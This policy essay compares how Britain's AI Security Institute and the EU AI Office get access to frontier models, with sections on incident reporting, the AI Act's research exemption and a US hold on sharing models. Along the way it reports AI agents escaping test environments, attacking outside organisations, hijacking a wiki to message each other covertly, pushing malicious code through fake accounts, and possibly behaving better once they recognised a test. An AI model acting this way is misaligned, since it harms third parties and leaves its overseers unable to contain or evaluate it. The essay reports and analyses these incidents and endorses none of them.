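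Finding evaluators who are both skilled and independent may be difficult. When appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff or resources. People who have recently tested frontier models usually did so by agreement with a lab. The rule doesn't automatically bar them, but a company could use it to object to an evaluator. AISI's staff would raise similar questions, since several of its leaders came from the labs.

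So far, the office's public work on testing has mostly been preparation. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and held a workshop on the qualifications that outside evaluators need. It also asked experts, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, for advice on "embedded evaluations", presumably tests that outsiders run from inside a company. The office may have tested some models privately, as AISI often does, but these notices suggest that it was still working out how to do such testing.

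### The same models, seen from London and Brussels

The AI Office does not appear to have had access to Mythos in the spring of 2026, when AISI tested it. When Virkkunen was asked in the European Parliament about Mythos and the office's technical capacity, she replied that access to models would become mandatory in August. Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which also supports the Commission's work.

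Anthropic may have chosen ENISA because a cybersecurity agency could use Mythos to find weaknesses in European networks. It may also have been wary of giving a dangerous model to the office that would soon be able to fine the company. Either way, the offer was voluntary, so it is not evidence that legal power produces access.

| Model | AISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tested it and published findings six days after the announcement | No known access; Anthropic offered the model to ENISA |
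| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Attacked its safeguards over several rounds before release | No known test |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No access before release | No known test, though its powers were in force |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Tested it on Zero Energy before release | No known test, though its powers were in force |

The first two models came out before August, while the AI Office still had no legal power, so they show only that AISI could get access without such power. The last two are slightly better evidence, because if the power to demand a model were enough, the office could have started evaluating either one soon after its release in the EU. But a regulator normally asks for documents first, and four months is not long for a new regulator to reach the testing stage.

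### What the office learned about the escaped agents

The Commission's powers have been more useful for getting information about accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

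The AI Office first learned about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI, which reported it under the AI Act. Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the clearest case so far of a regulator using legal power to get what companies had not provided voluntarily. AISI could have asked the companies for more, but it could not have fined them for refusing.

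The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how the companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

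*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The Commission may have sent a second round by then, with more specific questions about the attacks and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

The duty to report has not revealed everything. In September, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" but doesn't make clear how serious an incident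 has to be, so companies have some room to decide.

In another incident this spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv reported that the company had not notified the AI Office, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that it had. The spokesperson would not say when. If OpenAI filed the report months after the event, the law gave the office a record of the incident but no early warning.

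A body that relies on company reports also needs a way to check them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that nearly everything known about the attack came from OpenAI, although Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Experienced testers could try to reproduce the agents' behaviour or look for gaps in the logs. Without such testers, the office must rely mainly on whether the company's account seems plausible.

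### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Stanciuc summarises. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the attacks might count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

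The companies' best defence is probably the research exemption. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face likely falls outside the reporting rules, because it happened during testing of the kind that Article 2(8) exempts. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) take the opposite view of this attack in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that the rules may not cover future ones. Herbosch sits on the Commission's Scientific Panel, so this opinion is not fully independent, though the warning is not favourable to the Commission.

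The dispute may depend on which model was responsible. Two OpenAI models powered the agent, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a product available in Europe. A company can hardly say that a model it already sells is still in development, even if the accident happened in an internal test. The case for the exemption would be much stronger for an agent that ran only on an unreleased model.

If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission could inspect models on sale but would have little authority over those that labs use internally. Labs already use AI to build their next models, so some of the greatest danger might come from these internal models. AISI has no authority over them, but a lab can choose to give it access at any stage.

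### Power needs testers, and testers may need power

The power to demand access to a model is of little use to a body that can't test it. Before the Commission can order access, it has to specify which parts of a model it needs, by what technical means and by when. An inexperienced team could easily ask for the wrong thing, as the British government did with model weights in 2023. Once they have access, the testers have to build suitable tasks and notice if a model is performing below its ability.

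The AI Office also has to defend its findings against the company's objections. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and its lawyers and technical experts can see most of the evidence. A lab that spends billions on research could expose the faults in a poorly designed test. The AI Office may then have to prove its case in court, whereas AISI only needs to persuade a lab's engineers that a flaw is real.

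Expertise without legal powers also has limits. AISI could not make OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 or make Anthropic share Mythos 5.1 before release. A skilled team with legal powers could at least have demanded access to both models after release, and the power to hold back a release would have put much more pressure on the companies.

Labs may also cooperate with bodies like AISI because they fear regulation, and European experience gives this some support. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice before the Commission could enforce the law behind it. They had a practical reason to sign, because the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines and says other companies can expect more requests for information. Virkkunen also said that the August requests had not gone to every developer because the Commission had already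 been in close contact with some of them. The prospect of enforcement did not persuade Meta, which didn't sign.

But under the threat of European law, the labs mostly produced documents and promises. During the year before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic gave unreleased models to AISI in the UK, where legislation had stalled. If labs shared models mainly because they feared regulation, the AI Office should have received more of them than AISI did. The labs seem to have cared more about what each body could do with a model than about the threat of regulation.

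AISI might still benefit from European law. If the Commission asks a lab how it uses outside evaluators, the lab can point to its work with AISI, and a lab that had stopped using them would have to explain why. This can't account for AISI's first tests in 2024, before the European duties began, but it may be one reason the labs have kept cooperating. Cases where a lab gives AISI a model it never intends to offer in Europe would help separate this influence from AISI's own appeal.

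### Should Britain pass a law?

Labour had still not passed its promised AI law by early December 2026, although pressure for one had grown that autumn. Ministers proposed their clause on inspecting AI companies in October, and the business committee published its report on gaps in British arrangements in November. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

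The government says it wants both law and expertise. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, explained why in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" to protect the public, but said the government would not "look to law alone". He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

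The comparison is a good argument for building up AISI, but also for giving it legal backing. The inspectors of 1833 had a right to enter the mills, whereas AISI can inspect a frontier model only if the company agrees.

Narayan also argued that no country could deal with AI alone, partly because developers release increasingly capable models openly. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a national law to control open models, which people can download from anywhere. It is a much weaker objection to a power to inspect closed models, which stay on the companies' computers.

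A better reason for caution is that compulsion might spoil the cooperation AISI already has, such as its weekly meetings with OpenAI's engineers in 2025. A law can require a company to hand over a model and documents, but it can't easily make an engineer suggest where to look next. If AISI's private reports could become evidence against the company, its lawyers might want to approve every answer it gives AISI.

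Ministers could reduce this risk by using a legal power only when a lab refuses a reasonable request. Most testing could then continue informally, and AISI would have a way to respond to a case like Mythos 5.1. Labs would still know that a bad finding might lead to an order, but they already face that possibility in the EU. Britain would also get more immediate use from such a power than the EU has, because AISI already has the testers and the tests.

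Britain would have less economic leverage than the EU, however, because a lab that withdrew from Britain would lose a much smaller market. Britain would also risk a quarrel with Washington. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

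## What happens when the US government objects?

In September 2026 the US government interrupted AISI's access to new American models, although Britain had passed no AI law that might have provoked it. AISI's staff, budget and tests were much the same as in July, when it was still receiving models early. The episode is the closest thing to an experiment on whether expertise is enough to keep access, though the result is hard to interpret because AISI had just had a serious accident while testing one of Anthropic's models.

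### A smaller tester with a stronger government behind it

CAISI has 34 staff and less than a fifth of AISI's budget. Its budget per employee is higher, at about £370,000 compared with £330,000 at AISI, so the funding gap reflects its much smaller staff. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain's own shift from safety to security aligned it with the new American priorities. If that was the aim, it did not protect AISI in September 2026.

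Even so, the leading labs let CAISI test models before release. CAISI's skill is part of the reason, since it has found flaws that OpenAI hurried to fix. But CAISI also belongs to the US Department of Commerce, so a lab that turned it away would be refusing a department that can restrict exports of its models. AISI has no comparable leverage. The threat of export controls can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, almost two years before the department used such controls against a lab's new models.

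CAISI's exact role in the review process that the White House set up in 2026 is not public. Before the process existed, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that it would give the work to "intelligence and other government agencies", so CAISI presumably does only some of it. CAISI could hardly do all of it, because Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September, and three testing campaigns of the size described earlier would need 36 testers, more than CAISI's entire staff. Any delay in the American reviews would also delay a foreign tester who had to wait for them to finish.

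### How the White House gained a say over releases

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave officials 60 days to design a system for reviewing frontier models. Labs have "up to 30 days" before a release to submit a model, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The order states that the review is not a mandatory licence. Officials had argued for weeks over how compulsory to make the system.

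Ten days later the administration used a compulsory power. It put export controls on two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations. Anthropic shut down access to both. Masnick and Gellis (2026) report on the blog Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, which Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about. After a fortnight the government allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Restoring wider access took weeks of negotiation.

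Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which made the request about AISI in September. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complied but told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

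In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would also have to approve the lists of organisations receiving early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* calls this "de facto distribution authority" without legislation. The White House denied it, and an official quoted by Quartz (2026) said that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally correct, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose two products in June would think hard before refusing a request.

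The White House went over a draft of the review system with the labs on 4 August and decided to keep the details secret, so outsiders could not check whether a lab was free to share a model with an ally while American officials were still examining it. The system covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

None of this seemed to affect AISI until September. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle of Reuters in August that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model. Ticong points out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though the US government had restricted that model to selected American organisations.

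### The September hold

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. It said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to add partners at home and abroad. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The news worried officials, but the Cabinet Office said only that AISI was still working closely with the industry, "including Anthropic".

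On 24 September, two days after Andy Burnham met Trump at the United Nations, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the American official said that the labs are American companies and that the same policy had applied to "every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

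That aim makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding security flaws will find them in American software too, and AISI works closely with British intelligence. AISI's skill at cyber testing could even have made the US government more cautious.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The hold may have lasted much longer than the 17 days usually given, which is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. By 11 October, 40 days had passed since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI.

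The start date helps show who was responsible. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, dates the White House's request to September and says it prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. But pre-release testing of that model would have taken place in August. Either the White House asked earlier than Butcher reports, or Anthropic initially had another reason for holding the model back.

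The other obvious reason is the accident in AISI's July tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests after the accident, and could reasonably have wanted to see better containment before handing over a more capable model.

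But Anthropic did not stop all outside cyber testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two new models describes how the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards, using tasks sealed off from the outside world. AISI could have worked under similar conditions. Anthropic's announcement mentioned the US government but not the accident. The US government's wishes are therefore the more likely cause, though the accident may have made Anthropic more willing to comply.

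METR's experience also suggests that Anthropic was not choosing testers by size or expertise. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release and could see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let it interview an employee. METR is far smaller than AISI, but it is American and was assessing whether the model could speed up AI research, which is less sensitive than testing attacks on networks.

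### Which models did AISI miss?

Press accounts disagree about how many models AISI missed. Mythos 5.1 is the only well-documented case.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release, as AISI's director acknowledged |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly none before release |
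| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Tested shortly before release, with safeguards off |

The claim about Opus 5.5 comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which calls the model the second in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. The article relies on Politico's story about new models in general, which appeared two days after Opus 5.5 went on sale. AISI plausibly missed all three models released that day, but it could also have tested one or more of them before the request took effect.

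GPT-6 Astra does not fit easily with the White House's account. If Washington applied the same policy to every new frontier model, AISI should have had to wait for this one too. American testers may have finished with it first, or the policy may have been looser in practice than the official suggested.

AISI's loss was also smaller than the headlines implied. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. From 1 September anyone could pay to use Fable 5.1, so AISI could test that model's safeguards like any other customer. It lost access to Mythos 5.1, which answers sensitive questions more freely, and the chance to test in the weeks before the launch, when Anthropic could have fixed problems before users encountered them.

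Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Nobody knows whether AISI would have found one in August. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but that was another company's model, and AISI had help from inside that company.

### Why did the White House change its mind?

The only reported reason for the reversal is lobbying by Narayan, which Butcher relays from the Telegraph. Narayan's arguments are not public. They would help show whether the minister relied on AISI's expertise, by telling the Americans what it had found in earlier models, or on diplomacy, by appealing to the alliance.

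The White House was also becoming more willing to accept some oversight of AI companies. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, treats the reversal as part of this shift. If so, AISI benefited from a change that had little to do with the institute.

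Britain does not seem to have regained access by promising less regulation. Narayan called for tougher security at AI companies in a speech the next day, and ministers proposed the power to inspect those companies in the same month. Trump had complained that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The hold ended in October, while Britain was proposing more oversight, which suggests that this complaint was not the main reason for it.

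It's also possible that American officials had finished reviewing the September models. The request was for AISI to wait until the American review was over, but waiting can leave AISI with no access before launch. Suppose a lab submits a model 30 days before launch. If the American review takes 20 days, AISI gets ten, and if it takes all 30, AISI gets none. Ten days would be enough for some work, since AISI ran its hardest cyber range on GPT-6.2 Astra in four, but not for a campaign like the three-month one on GPT-5's safeguards.

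### Washington's permission and AISI's value

The hold is strong evidence that expertise cannot outweigh the wishes of the labs' home government. AISI had tested Anthropic's models for more than two years, and Anthropic had redesigned a safeguard after joint testing by the British and American institutes, yet it did not resist in public. Politico reported that the companies raised no objection to the White House's request, according to Kommersant. Refusing might have brought another export ban, while skipping one British test would do a lab little harm in the short run.

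AISI's expertise may still matter despite the hold. Among close American allies, only Britain is known to have received Mythos for testing in the spring, and Washington's permission can't explain that difference.

A more flattering explanation for AISI is that Washington quickly realised it needed the British testers. AISI has the larger team, and the two institutes had tested Kimi K3 together in July. American officials would lose useful help if AISI fell behind on American models. This is plausible, but the speed of the reversal is weak evidence for it, because Washington could have reversed just as quickly as a favour to an ally or because the American reviews had ended.

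The hold is therefore more informative than the reversal. On either reading, Cavanaugh and Camilleri are right that AISI can no longer take its access for granted. They recommend that it do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as research on identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. They also think AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. That independence would be useful in international negotiations, but it also meant that AISI had to wait behind American testers in September.

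To separate the two readings, it would help to know whether the White House now lets labs share unreleased models with other allies' institutes. If it does, and the labs still choose only AISI, that would point to AISI's expertise. If the White House made an exception for Britain alone, diplomacy would explain the return of AISI's access at least as well. The reports of the reversal mention only AISI, but other countries' institutes had no known early access to lose, so the reports don't show whether the White House treats them differently.

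OpenAI has given AISI encouragingly deep access since October. It let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release without its safeguards, which is at least as deep as AISI's earlier access for cyber tests. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate studies of the July accident side by side, which shows that they were cooperating. But Anthropic's study was about Mythos 5, which AISI had already tested, so it did not require access to anything new.

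AISI had apparently looked at some newer models by then. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they had recognised they were in a test. AISI may have examined these models only after their release, but it was evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic in public less than two weeks after regaining access.

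The dates on which CAISI and AISI receive each new model would be better evidence than any of this. Same-day access would mean the US government is treating AISI as a partner in the testing, while a regular delay of, say, three weeks for AISI would mean the hold has continued in a milder form. Labs could settle the question by publishing both dates in their system cards.
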